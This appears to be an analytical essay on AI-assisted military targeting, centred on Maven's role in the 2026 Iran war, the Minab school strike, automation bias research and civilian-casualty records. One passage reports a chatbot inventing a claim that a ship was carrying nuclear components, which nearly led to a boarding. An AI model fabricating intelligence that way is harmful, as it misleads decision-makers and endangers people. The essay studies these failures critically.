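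Accounts of Claude's part in this differ. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* credits it with suggesting roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes a smaller role, scanning relevant documents and summarising them for Maven. heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* also concludes that a chatbot like Claude apparently wasn't decisive in choosing targets. These accounts may conflict less than they seem to, because if most of the first day's targets were already on file, a model that sorted and ranked them could seem to have suggested them all.

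Officials praised the speed. Admiral Brad Cooper, who heads US Central Command, said in March that AI let his leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told a Palantir conference that commanders could now identify a target, choose how to attack it and act, all in one system. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted a claim that AI could cut work that took hours or even days to seconds.

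Much of this is believable, because the work is mostly searching, sorting and planning. American officers told The Wall Street Journal that human analysts can examine at most 4% of the intelligence the U.S. military typically collects, according to The Decoder's *U.S. Military strikes 3,000 targets in Iran with AI support*. Planning an attack usually involves about 40 specialists, and changing one target can change the aircraft, crews and fuel needed. Software can recalculate all of these at once.

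The effect on civilians depends on how the army uses the time it saves. It could check each target for longer, or it could strike more targets or employ fewer people. In a series of exercises, 20 people from the army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Palantir's software, matched the targeting record the corps had set in Iraq with more than 2,000 staff.

### A thousand decisions an hour

The same corps set itself the goal of making 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, a figure critics often quote. NDTV describes the task as sorting 1,000 objects into friend or foe. The time available to check each decision depends on how many people share the work. One person would have 3.6 seconds per decision, 20 people would have 72 seconds each, and 2,000 people would have two hours each.

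Seventy-two seconds may be enough to confirm that a picture shows a tank in an armoured column. It is nowhere near enough to find out what a building is used for. The goal was also much faster than the war in Iran:

| Pace | One target every | Time per target if 20 people share the work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour (the goal) | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours (first day in Iran) | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
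| 13,000 targets in 38 days (the American campaign) | 4.2 minutes | 84 minutes |

The table assumes 20 people working around the clock. Central Command had many more, and a target list prepared in advance. But staff probably considered more targets than they struck, and each one needed several decisions. So the averages don't show how long anyone spent on a particular target. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that the time operators have to review the intelligence is "exceedingly small", though he gave no figure.

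Having less time per target can increase mistakes beyond the increase from having more targets. If staff consider N targets, a share e of them are wrong, and reviewers catch a share r of the wrong ones, then N × e × (1 − r) mistakes get through. A hypothetical staff that reviews 50 targets a day, of which 2% are wrong, and catches 80% of the errors lets through one mistake every five days. If it reviews 20 times as many targets, or 1,000 a day, and hurry reduces the share of errors it catches to 40%, it lets through 12 mistakes a day, which is 60 times as many. To let through only one mistake every five days at that pace, the reviewers would have to catch 99% of the errors.

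### The strike on the school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guard naval base. Maps had marked it as a school since at least 2013, according to investigations cited by ProPublica. By 2017, walls and separate entrances seem to have cut it off from the base. Torpey (2026) reports in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* that a 2018 satellite image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school also had a website and appeared on Google Maps. Some pupils were children of Guard officers from the base, and others were local children.

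Saturday, 28 February, was a school day, as Saturdays are in Iran. The Associated Press's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* describes the morning from interviews and video. At about 9:40, bombs began falling on Tehran. When the news reached Minab, the teachers decided to send the children home and telephoned their parents. At 10:15, state media announced that schools across the country would close. One father collected his ten-year-old son and offered two young relatives a lift, but they said their own father was on his way. The ten-year-old's father heard the explosions about ten minutes later. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10:45.

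The attack hit at least five buildings in the compound. Torpey reports that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school, while the Associated Press could not establish how many did.

Counts of the dead range from 156 to 182. O'Connor gives 156, including 120 children. Iranian authorities told The New York Times that at least 175 people died. CNN cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, but the Associated Press cites state media for 168 deaths in total. The best-supported count comes from Airwars, whose researchers spent months matching names to identities. They identified 157 of the dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger and 26 school staff, and put the total between 157 and 168.

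### How the school stayed on the target list

Officers at Central Command set the coordinates for the strike using Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) data that was years out of date, according to The New York Times (2026). The DIA supplies the military with intelligence on foreign forces.

In 2019 an analyst noticed changes at the site and logged remarks in a digital intelligence tool, but nobody had linked that tool to the official database from which the military develops targets. According to The Decoder's summary of the Los Angeles Times, at least two intelligence databases have never had such a link. The official database, called MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on people typing in updates. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, pointed out long-standing problems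 with the system in 2020.

People reviewed the building several times after that, but no one updated the database. They used images that were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If so, the images were newer than the one that shows the playground, and a reviewer looking for signs of a school might have found some, though a reviewer who expected a naval facility had less reason to look.

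The last routine review should have come in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. According to Albergotti's sources, human reviewers look over the targets at that stage and, if they notice an anomaly, can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. This order is unhelpful because the software is good at detecting small changes between images but runs only after a person has noticed something odd.

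Staff could also have used target vetting, the optional check on the intelligence. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but The Decoder could not say whether that review included vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting on the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable.

Commanders apparently had warnings too. In July, CNN reported that senior commanders had bypassed alerts that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that they did so for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets at the start of the war, and that this contributed directly to the strike on the school. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds that the alerts were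 part of the Pentagon's target-development platform and repeatedly prompted users to verify the intelligence again. Both articles rely on CNN's anonymous sources, so they count as one account.

Bypassing such an alert may have seemed less reckless at the time than it does now. The alert flags old records, and these are often still correct. Most naval bases, for example, are still naval bases ten years later. Suppose 400 of 1,000 target files carry the alert and only four of those are wrong. A commander who has staff check all 400 will learn that 396 were correct. But one of the other four could be a school, and the law requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target.

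### What Bloomberg found about Maven

In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased inquiry had described several preventable failures, including bad intelligence and old satellite imagery. According to Torpey's summary, some people at Central Command had also relied too much on Maven. Staff entered the Minab site into the system along with other candidates, and the system recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list that had once taken hours now took minutes.

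Some users expected Maven to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it isn't clear why. A Palantir spokesperson said that the company was not responsible for the quality of the data or for finding gaps in the intelligence, and that nothing showed its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the company's contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data.

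Palantir's reply is a reasonable account of who was responsible for what, but it also shows how the check disappeared. Users left it to the software, while the company expected them to do it. After the strike, Palantir added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. The features have already caught some anomalies, according to a person familiar with the work.

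Bloomberg's account seems to conflict with CNN's. If the targeting platform displayed warnings about old records, users had no need to hope that Maven would do so. The alerts may have appeared in a different system, or reached senior commanders but not the people compiling the list. Or staff may have known the records were old and assumed that any record Maven recommended had passed a further test. Only the full inquiry could establish what happened.

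### The unreleased Pentagon report

O'Connor reports that the Pentagon still hadn't released that inquiry by 26 November. Some of its staff had known within hours that American forces had hit the school, according to Bloomberg's sources. Within a week, the military had completed the first two stages of its battle damage assessment, which cover whether a strike hit its target and what it damaged. The officer leading the separate investigation submitted findings in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials meant to hold the report until after the 3 November midterm elections (cited in DeCamp, 2026, *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms*). After an American drone killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon took less than a month to accept responsibility and give details.

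By early July, the military had also not ordered the third stage of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, review all the relevant intelligence. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a notable strike. They linked it to events a year earlier, when a DIA assessment of American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites contradicted President Trump's claims of success and the agency's director lost his job. But a US official told CNN that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage and took longer because the failures went back years.

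The delay matters because Central Command restricted what investigators learned from their interviews to a handful of officers, while other commanders were still choosing targets in Iran and could have used it.

In September a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime by recklessly launching an indiscriminate attack despite knowing of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. No American official has gone that far. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that a serious violation is a war crime only if someone commits it deliberately or recklessly. Staff who had never learned of the school would therefore have a better defence than commanders who bypassed warnings. The Pentagon declined to comment on the UN report, and Trump has said he doesn't think the United States carried out the strike.

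### Three explanations for the strike

Commentators have blamed the strike on human error, on speed and trust in software, and on cuts to the staff who protect civilians. Each explanation fits some of the facts better than others:

| Explanation | What it explains | What it leaves unexplained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People failed, and AI could have caught the error | Why the record was wrong for years, and why nobody used the public evidence of a school | Why commanders bypassed warnings they already had |
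| Speed and trust in the software removed the check | Why commanders bypassed the warnings, and why users left stale records for Maven to find | Why nobody corrected the record in the years before the war |
| Cuts to civilian-protection staff mattered | Why no specialist in civilian harm reviewed the site | Why the record was already wrong before the cuts |

Albergotti argues for the first explanation. He says AI would be unlikely to make this mistake because it can take in far more information than a human-led system, and a simple internet search would have been enough to avoid it. Palantir's new features support his argument. But he was writing in March, before CNN reported the bypassed warnings and Bloomberg reported the reliance on Maven. The AI that the military had on 28 February processed the site and recommended it. Maven's ability to recognise objects matters little here, because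 it had received the wrong label along with the coordinates and nobody had asked it to recognise the building.

A person could have done the search too. Checking each of 1,000 targets against public maps for ten minutes would take about 167 hours, or one working day for 21 analysts. Even if planners had considered five times as many candidates, the same analysts could have finished in a week. Former officials who spoke to ProPublica estimated that the United States had months to prepare. Speed on the day of the attack therefore can't fully excuse the missing check, because staff could have done it before the war began.

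That weakens the second explanation if it means the software moved too fast for anyone to keep up. The explanation is more convincing if it is about priorities. The administration wanted an overwhelming opening attack, and Bloomberg's sources said that hitting more than 1,000 targets in a day left less time for further confirmation. Maven made such an attack easier to plan, and commanders then had so many targets that re-verifying them would have delayed the attack or shortened the list.

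About 200 people across the Pentagon had worked on reducing civilian harm under a plan adopted in 2022, and roughly 90% of those jobs have been cut. Central Command's team of ten fell to one, though ProPublica reports that the Pentagon refilled a handful of posts to help with the Iran campaign. Before a war, such teams would map where civilians live and work, and update the no-strike list. To look at 1,000 targets in 20 working days, each member of a team of ten would have had to review five a day, while one person working alone would have had to review 50.

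No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's centre for civilian protection, told the Associated Press that the no-strike list was known to be out of date while he was there. The centre was working on the list when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut its staff in 2025. The centre might have added the school by February 2026, but it would have had to find the school among the protected sites of a country of some 90 million people. The former staff who say they could have made a difference lost their jobs in the cuts, so they have a reason to stress what the programme could do.

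Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. But he also blamed the decline of targeting as a career during two decades of counterterrorism. In 2017, he could barely find people to fill the jobs. That decline would help explain why several reviews left the record unchanged.

The explanations mostly concern different stages. An old database and too few skilled people produced the error, and the cuts removed a team that might have found it. Commanders in a hurry to attack then overrode the last warning. If CNN's account is right, that last step most weakens the optimists' case, because many of their proposals use software to warn a commander about civilians. Commanders at Minab had a warning, though only a general one about old records, and they went ahead. An alert that named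 the building and gave the reasons it looked like a school would be much harder to dismiss. It would work more reliably still if staff could not send a target forward until someone had recorded an answer.

### Experiments on automation bias

Bloomberg's findings suggest automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to follow wrong advice, or to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it. The Central Command users who expected Maven to flag stale records apparently made the second mistake.

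In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had a computer aid that was usually right but did not report certain events. Students without the aid responded correctly to 97% of those events, and students with it to only 59%, although the gauges gave both groups the information they needed.

In the more recent *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Colin Holbrook and colleagues showed people a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one of the images without its mark. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, after which they could change it and decided whether to fire a missile. The robot's advice was random, and the researchers had warned participants that it could be wrong. When it disagreed, participants changed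 their minds in most cases, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%.

Deferring to a machine is sensible when it has better information than you do, and the participants had seen each image only briefly. An analyst with an hour and a second source might be harder to sway, but a reviewer with 72 seconds and the same file the software used is in much the same position as the participants.

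Training may help, but a little could make things worse. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran an aircraft-identification experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, a short course on a new targeting system could make them trust it more.

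None of these experiments used professional targeting staff in a war. Real staff have more training and work in teams where a colleague may object, but they also have superiors waiting for the target list. Military officials told The Wall Street Journal that they already worry about overreliance, and that people inside the forces describe it as "The computer said to do this."

One recent incident resembles the experiments more closely than Minab does. Torpey describes a special operations analyst whose chatbot invented a claim that a Chinese-flagged ship in the Middle East was carrying nuclear weapon components to Iran. American forces nearly boarded the ship. The error originated in the software, whereas at Minab the software passed on an error that people had made years earlier.

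### What would make a check work

*AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee human control. The school shows one reason. Several people reviewed the building, but a second reviewer who reads the same database as the first adds little. A reviewer who started from a public map instead of the military file would have provided an independent check.

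Larry Lewis, who has advised the Pentagon on civilian harm, told O'Connor that whether a person or a machine decides matters less than whether anyone checks the answer afterwards. In his experience, civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and an AI that copies what staff already do will make the same errors faster. Checking afterwards requires records of what the software contributed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports that when journalists asked about one deadly airstrike, a US military spokesperson said there was "no way of knowing" whether it had relied on AI. Without such records, the military can't compare mistakes in strikes that used AI with mistakes in those that didn't.

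## What records of civilian harm show

Guided bombs tested the hope that accuracy would spare civilians long before AI did, and they have left a longer record.

### Guided bombs before AI

Half of the American bombs dropped on Germany in the Second World War landed within about a kilometre of their aimpoints, a distance called the circular error probable. The US Air Force gives a figure of five metres or less for its satellite-guided bombs. If misses follow a bell curve in every direction, the chance that a bomb lands within r metres of its aimpoint is 1 − 2^(−(r/c)²), where c is the circular error probable. The chance of hitting a factory that extends 30 metres from its centre is then about one in 1,600 for a wartime bomb and almost 100% for a guided one. A wartime air force therefore had to drop about 1,600 bombs for each expected hit, and the rest fell on the surrounding area.

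Allied bombing in the Second World War killed at least 300,000 people in Germany, most of them civilians. No American air campaign of the past 30 years has killed close to that many. Guided bombs explain part of the decline, because they let commanders destroy a factory without destroying the town around it if they choose to. Deaths also fell because Western air forces stopped deliberately burning whole cities, as the Allies had done.

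Once nearly every bomb hits where it is aimed, better guidance does little more to protect civilians. In May 1999, during NATO's air war over Kosovo, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three people. The CIA had meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency but picked the wrong building, partly because its maps were out of date. Twenty-seven years later, the school in Minab was on the target list for much the same reason.

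The American-led coalition called its air campaign against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria the most precise in history. According to PBS's *Systemic shortfalls obscure true civilian cost of U.S. airstrikes against ISIS*, the United States had launched 31,406 strikes when it admitted accidentally killing 1,139 civilians, or one for every 28 strikes. The coalition has since raised its figure to 1,437, but Airwars counts at least 8,198, nearly six times as many and roughly one civilian for every four strikes. Either rate is far below what wartime bombing of the same cities would have caused, but the two counts lead to very different conclusions about how well precise strikes spare civilians.

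Watching a target for longer doesn't guarantee fewer deaths either. In a study described by Common Dreams (2013), Larry Lewis used military data from mid-2010 to mid-2011 and found that American drone strikes in Afghanistan were about ten times as likely to cause civilian casualties as strikes by crewed aircraft. The comparison would be unfair if commanders gave drones the harder targets, but it is some evidence that a drone's long view of a target isn't enough to protect the people near it.

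### Why accurate bombs still kill civilians

According to CNA, misidentification caused about half of the civilian casualties that American forces inflicted in Afghanistan. For example, troops in an area with daily attacks on coalition forces mistook girls cutting grass with sickles for men with weapons, and a sniper mistook a farmer in a ditch for a fighter. CNA also attributes 17% of American casualties in the 2003 invasion of Iraq to soldiers misidentifying each other. Soldiers don't want to shoot their comrades, so much of this misidentification must come from bad information rather than indifference.

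The best evidence on Iraq and Syria comes from the Pentagon's own files. Azmat Khan, a *New York Times* journalist, sued for more than 1,300 assessments of reported civilian casualties from September 2014 to January 2018. Military investigators had judged just over 200 of the reports credible, meaning that a strike had more likely than not harmed a civilian. Khan then went to the sites of 60 of those incidents. Hathaway and Khan (2024), in *“Mistakes” in War*, compare what the files contain with what she found:

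| Share of credible incidents | In the Pentagon's files | At the sites visited |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attackers mistook civilians for fighters | 4% | 17% |
| Attackers failed to detect civilians | about 20% | 37% |
| Children among the dead or injured | 27% | 62% |

At the sites visited, misidentification was a factor in nearly a third of the deaths and injuries, and failure to detect civilians was a factor in nearly three quarters. Some strikes involved both errors. RAND's *Trying to Forestall the Next Civilian Casualty Horror* (2022) finds both in the 2021 Kabul strike, where the children were outside the frame of the drone's video.

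These findings support the optimists' case, because the leading causes of harm are now mistakes about who is there. Better information might prevent some of those mistakes, while better weapon guidance can't. Analysts often decided that no civilians were nearby after scanning an area for a few seconds, and software could watch the same area for hours. In Ramadi, a crew saw someone drag an "unknown heavy object" into a building, and a later review found that the object was probably a child. Software trained to detect people might well have flagged that possibility.

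Other cases in the files would have been harder for software to prevent. In September 2015, analysts decided that two homes in Mosul were an ISIS coordination centre, partly because men stood outside and opened a gate for arriving cars. They saw no weapons but reasoned that ISIS fighters keep weapons out of sight. The strike killed four civilians. North of Raqqa, a task force looking for an explosives factory thought white bags in a compound held ammonium nitrate. It hit a truck that had left the compound, took the blast as proof that the truck had carried explosives, and got approval to bomb three buildings. Military analysts later concluded that the site was more likely a cotton gin.

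The analysts had already decided what the gate and the bags meant, so sharper images would not have helped much. A language model might have helped by listing innocent explanations, if anyone had been willing to stop and read them.

Sometimes the attackers already knew about the civilians, so a better detector would have given them no new information. The coalition took a hospital in Mosul off its restricted list after concluding that civilians had left and ISIS was using it as a headquarters. A week before the strike, coalition staff saw children there. They decided that attacking at night would deal with the problem, and the strike killed at least four civilians.

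CNA (2024) found a similar mix in more than 2,000 cases of civilian harm from two decades of operations. It sorted the failures behind them into four types: breakdowns in communication and command, poor understanding of the civilian surroundings, bias and false assumptions, and failure to look for ways to reduce the harm. Software that detects people mainly helps with understanding the surroundings. In *Emerging Technologies and Civilian Harm Mitigation*, CNA divides the causes into 12 pathways and expects no solution to remove the risk completely.

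The gap between the files and the sites is also a problem for anyone building the software. If an army trained or tested a system on its own casualty files, many of the records would be wrong, mostly by counting too few civilians.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Project Maven's software reached American special forces at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), a joint investigation by Airwars and The Intercept, compares the years before and after, using counts from Airwars, which tracks alleged American strikes in Somalia. The deaths per strike are calculated from the investigation's figures.

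| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, at least | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The average number of deaths per strike rose by about a third. With 153 strikes, it would have had to fall by 58%, to 0.16, for total deaths to stay at 25.

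Most of the additional deaths came from the increase in strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the increase in strikes accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for about 19. The higher rate could also be due to chance. The share of strikes that harmed civilians rose from one in seven (about nine of 64) to one in five (about 31 of 153), but if the risk per strike had not changed, chance alone would produce a gap at least that wide about one time in four.

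The larger difficulty is that the rules for strikes changed at nearly the same time. American forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. According to The Intercept (2020), President Trump removed that requirement in parts of Somalia in March 2017 by designating them "areas of active hostilities". His administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike, with or without Maven.

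It would be better to start in April 2017, after the rules changed, and compare the months before and after Maven arrived. But that would leave only about eight months of strikes before its arrival, probably too few to detect anything but a very large effect.

It also isn't clear how much the forces in Somalia used the software, since special operators there disconnected the first version. If they seldom relied on it, Maven can't have caused much of the increase, and the figures are a poor test of what good software could do. Shabibi quotes Maven's integration lead, Colin Carroll, who described Somalia as "more of a free-for-all" than America's better-known wars. That made it a convenient place to try new software, but it also meant that few outsiders were checking the results.

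The counts also have problems. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that Airwars' total of alleged strikes for 2023 may include attacks by other forces. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, an archived page that leaves out weakly supported reports, gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths from 2007 to 2025. The comparison has at least 104 deaths in only four years, so it probably includes some reports that the stricter count excludes. The US military has confirmed five deaths in all, which is too few for any comparison.

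A strike after Maven's arrival shows how such official figures come about. In 2018 the military announced that a missile near El Buur had killed five "terrorists". Rainforest Journalism Fund's *Civilians Killed by U.S. Drone Strike in Somalia* (2023) reports that the dead included a 22-year-old woman and her four-year-old daughter. An internal review found that the analysts had felt pressured to strike as quickly as possible and had disagreed about who was in the targeted vehicle.

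Palantir, which joined Maven after Google left the project in 2018, told Airwars and The Intercept that its technology is critical to protecting civilians. The company may reasonably object to anyone judging its current system by software from 2017, but the current system will be hard to judge in Somalia. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the official count of 104 strikes is a record, and that US Africa Command stopped publishing its casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025.

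### The strike at Barisha

Few strikes can be tied to AI, so a case from Syria is unusually useful as evidence. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha. They focused most of their surveillance on the compound. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer named Barakat was riding home with two friends after a day at an olive press. Maven's software detected their vehicle, which human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, and blew off Barakat's right arm.

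Shabibi's account of Maven's role in this comes from Manson's book. The military rejected Barakat's claim that it had harmed civilians. After NPR, the American public radio network, investigated, the military opened a second review but never released the results.

If Barakat's account is right, the software worked as intended and quickly found a vehicle that people had overlooked in the dark. It could not distinguish labourers from ISIS reinforcements, and the commander, with a raid under way, apparently didn't wait to find out who was inside. Without the detection, there might have been no attack on the three men. But if the vehicle had carried fighters, the same alert could have saved American lives, which is why commanders want such software and why one case can't show whether it does more harm than good.

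### Civilian deaths in the Iran war

The 2026 war with Iran is a much larger case, and monitoring groups disagree widely about the total killed. The main counts cover the 40 days from 28 February to the ceasefire of 8 April. NIAC's *Civilian Casualties and Housing Damage in Iran* reports that HRANA, the news agency of the American-based group Human Rights Activists in Iran, documented 1,701 civilian deaths, including at least 254 children. Hengaw, a Norwegian-based organisation, published its count in *At least 7,650 killed in 40 days of war, including 1,030 civilians* (2026). Iran Human Rights reports the figures of Iran's Foundation of Martyrs and Veterans Affairs, a state body.

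| Count | All deaths | Civilians | Military |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HRANA | 3,636 | 1,701 | 1,221, with 714 unclassified |
| Hengaw | at least 7,650 | 1,030 | at least 6,620 |
| Foundation of Martyrs | 3,468 | 45%, or about 1,560 | not given |

Iranian officials have given inconsistent counts of civilian deaths, and *Iran Says Nearly Half of Iranians Killed by US-Israeli Bombing Campaign* quotes one who put the number at 1,460. Still, the civilian counts are within a factor of two of each other, while Hengaw's military count is more than five times HRANA's. HRANA thought that many more soldiers had died than it could confirm. The reported civilian share of the dead, whether 13.5% or nearly half, therefore depends mostly on how many soldiers the source could count. It is safer to say that the strikes killed between 1,000 and 1,700 civilians whom observers could identify.

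The true number may be higher. A British government briefing on Free Movement (2026) describes a near-total internet blackout and says the authorities seized satellite devices that people used to get around it. The fighting also resumed after the April ceasefire. *Iran war escalation raises concern over civilian death toll* (AlaaElDin and Singh, 2026) reports 18 deaths from one night of American strikes in September, four of them at a wedding. In November, Press TV's *623 children among nearly 7,200 killed in US-Israeli attacks on Iran* (2026) reported a new official total, but Press TV is state media and the total includes deaths from the June 2025 war.

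HRANA's *Between Missiles and Repression* documents 12,798 attacks by the United States and Israel up to 8 April, though its researchers don't consider the list complete. HRANA's own count of the dead gives about 0.13 civilian deaths per attack, or 0.19 if all the unclassified dead were civilians. Both figures are well below the 0.52 for Somalia, but this doesn't show that targeting had improved, because strikes in Somalia are mostly aimed at people, while many in Iran hit ships, radars and missile launchers with few civilians nearby.

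The average also doesn't show how uneven the harm was. Deaths at the school in Minab alone make up about 9% of the civilian deaths that HRANA recorded. On the same day, American missiles killed 21 civilians in a residential area of Lamerd, according to Responsible Statecraft's *The US kill count in Iran makes the phrase ‘precision strikes’ absurd* (2026). Khan told the magazine that she had seen the same problems in Iran as in her earlier work, and that misidentification was among the biggest.

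Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, writes that the AI system Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes on Iran. The news story he links to dates from 20 March, about halfway through the campaign, so it can't be the source for the full total. But if he is even roughly right, there were hardly any American strikes without Maven to compare with the rest.

### How to measure AI's effect

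A fair test would need the military to disclose which strikes used AI and what the AI did in each, because finding a target, ranking it and checking for civilians nearby could have opposite effects on the death toll. The number of strikes that used Maven is classified, and Shabibi thinks that working out AI's role across enough cases is "nigh impossible". Turse (2026) reports in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* that the Pentagon also scrapped a records database when it cut the staff who work on protecting civilians.

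Researchers would then have to compare each AI strike with one carried out without AI that had the same kind of target, surroundings, weapon and rules of engagement. Suppose that strikes harm civilians 2% of the time in the desert and 20% of the time in towns, whether or not AI is involved. An army uses AI for 100 strikes, 80 of them in the desert, and carries out another 100 without it, 80 of them in towns. About six of the AI strikes will harm civilians, against about 16 of the others. AI will seem to have cut the harm by two thirds, but the difference comes entirely from where the strikes took place.

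The sample also has to be large. If one strike in seven harms civilians and AI halves that rate, researchers would need about 300 strikes with AI and 300 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups in Somalia had 64 and 153 strikes. Iran had thousands, but almost all of them used Maven, so the useful comparison there is between versions of the software. For instance, Palantir added checks on old intelligence after the Minab strike. If commands received those checks at different times, researchers could compare strikes made with and without them in the same weeks.

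Counts of civilian deaths have to come from investigations on the ground, because the military's files miss so many. Investigators also need to agree on who counts as a civilian. Hathaway and Khan recount that after a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, Central Command acknowledged killing 16 fighters and four civilians but did not classify another 60 dead as civilians, partly because women and children in ISIS sometimes took up arms. Changing how the dead are classified could make a weapon look more humane even if it killed just as many people.

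The result should include the total number of strikes and deaths, the number of deaths per strike, and the number of strikes that staff called off after a warning. Casualty counts never include cancelled strikes, but most of the protective software's benefit would come from them.

According to RAND, the Air Force investigates crashes thoroughly without punishing those involved, and uses the findings directly to prepare for later missions. In 2022, before Maven's use in Iran, RAND proposed handling civilian harm in a similar way.

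## Whether better targeting wins wars

Even if AI makes strikes more accurate and safer for civilians, the army using it may not win. Since the 1960s, American commanders have repeatedly expected better sensors and networks to transform war. The technology often did much of what its designers promised, but the wars had mixed results.

### The sensor barrier on the Ho Chi Minh Trail

From late 1967 to early 1973, American aircraft dropped thousands of microphones and seismic detectors along the Ho Chi Minh Trail, the jungle roads through Laos that North Vietnam used to supply its forces in the South. The sensors sent radio signals to aircraft overhead, which relayed them to a computer centre in Thailand. Software there estimated each convoy's speed and direction and sent pilots the locations to bomb. In his 1996 book *The Closed World*, the historian Paul Edwards writes that bombs usually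 fell within about five minutes of the first signal and that the operation cost nearly $1 billion a year.

The system could detect trucks at night and under trees, but it was much worse at showing what the bombs had hit. In 1971 Senate staff reported that the air force claimed to have destroyed more trucks in a year than the American embassy thought existed in all of North Vietnam. The North Vietnamese played recordings of truck engines near the sensors and drove animals past them. Supplies kept arriving, and in spring 1972 North Vietnam attacked the South with hundreds of tanks, some of them brought down the trail.

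General William Westmoreland, who had commanded American forces in Vietnam, was optimistic about such devices. In a speech in October 1969, as the army's chief of staff, he predicted that within ten years computers and data links would let armies find, track and target enemy forces almost instantly, reducing the need for large forces. He was right about much of the equipment, though it took longer to arrive. But the Vietnam War ended in 1975 with North Vietnamese tanks in Saigon, two years after American troops had left. South Vietnam's main problem was that it couldn't survive without American help, and the sensors had never addressed that.

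### The Gulf War of 1991

In early 1991 the American-led coalition bombed Iraqi forces for more than five weeks before its 100-hour ground attack. Less than a tenth of the bombs were guided, but these destroyed bunkers, bridges and individual tanks far more reliably than older weapons. Tanks parked in open desert were easy to find, especially with sensors that detected their heat.

The mobile launchers for Iraq's Scud missiles were much harder to hit. Global Security Review's *Why the "First AI War" is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) describes how their crews fired and moved before American forces could strike. Aircrews and special forces reported destroying about 100 launchers, but the US Air Force's official survey of the campaign could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed any. The hunt probably still helped, because Iraq's daily missile launches fell after about the first week.

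The coalition achieved its stated aim of driving Iraq out of Kuwait. Some American planners had also hoped that bombing command bunkers and communications would bring down Saddam Hussein, but parts of his Republican Guard escaped and helped him crush uprisings that spring.

### Owens and network-centric warfare

Admiral William Owens, the second-highest-ranking American officer in the mid-1990s, argued in *Lifting the Fog of War* (2000) that linking sensors, computers and weapons could show a commander nearly everything of military importance in an area 200 miles on each side. Other officers developed a similar idea called "network-centric warfare", in which units share one picture of the battlefield and so can act faster with fewer troops.

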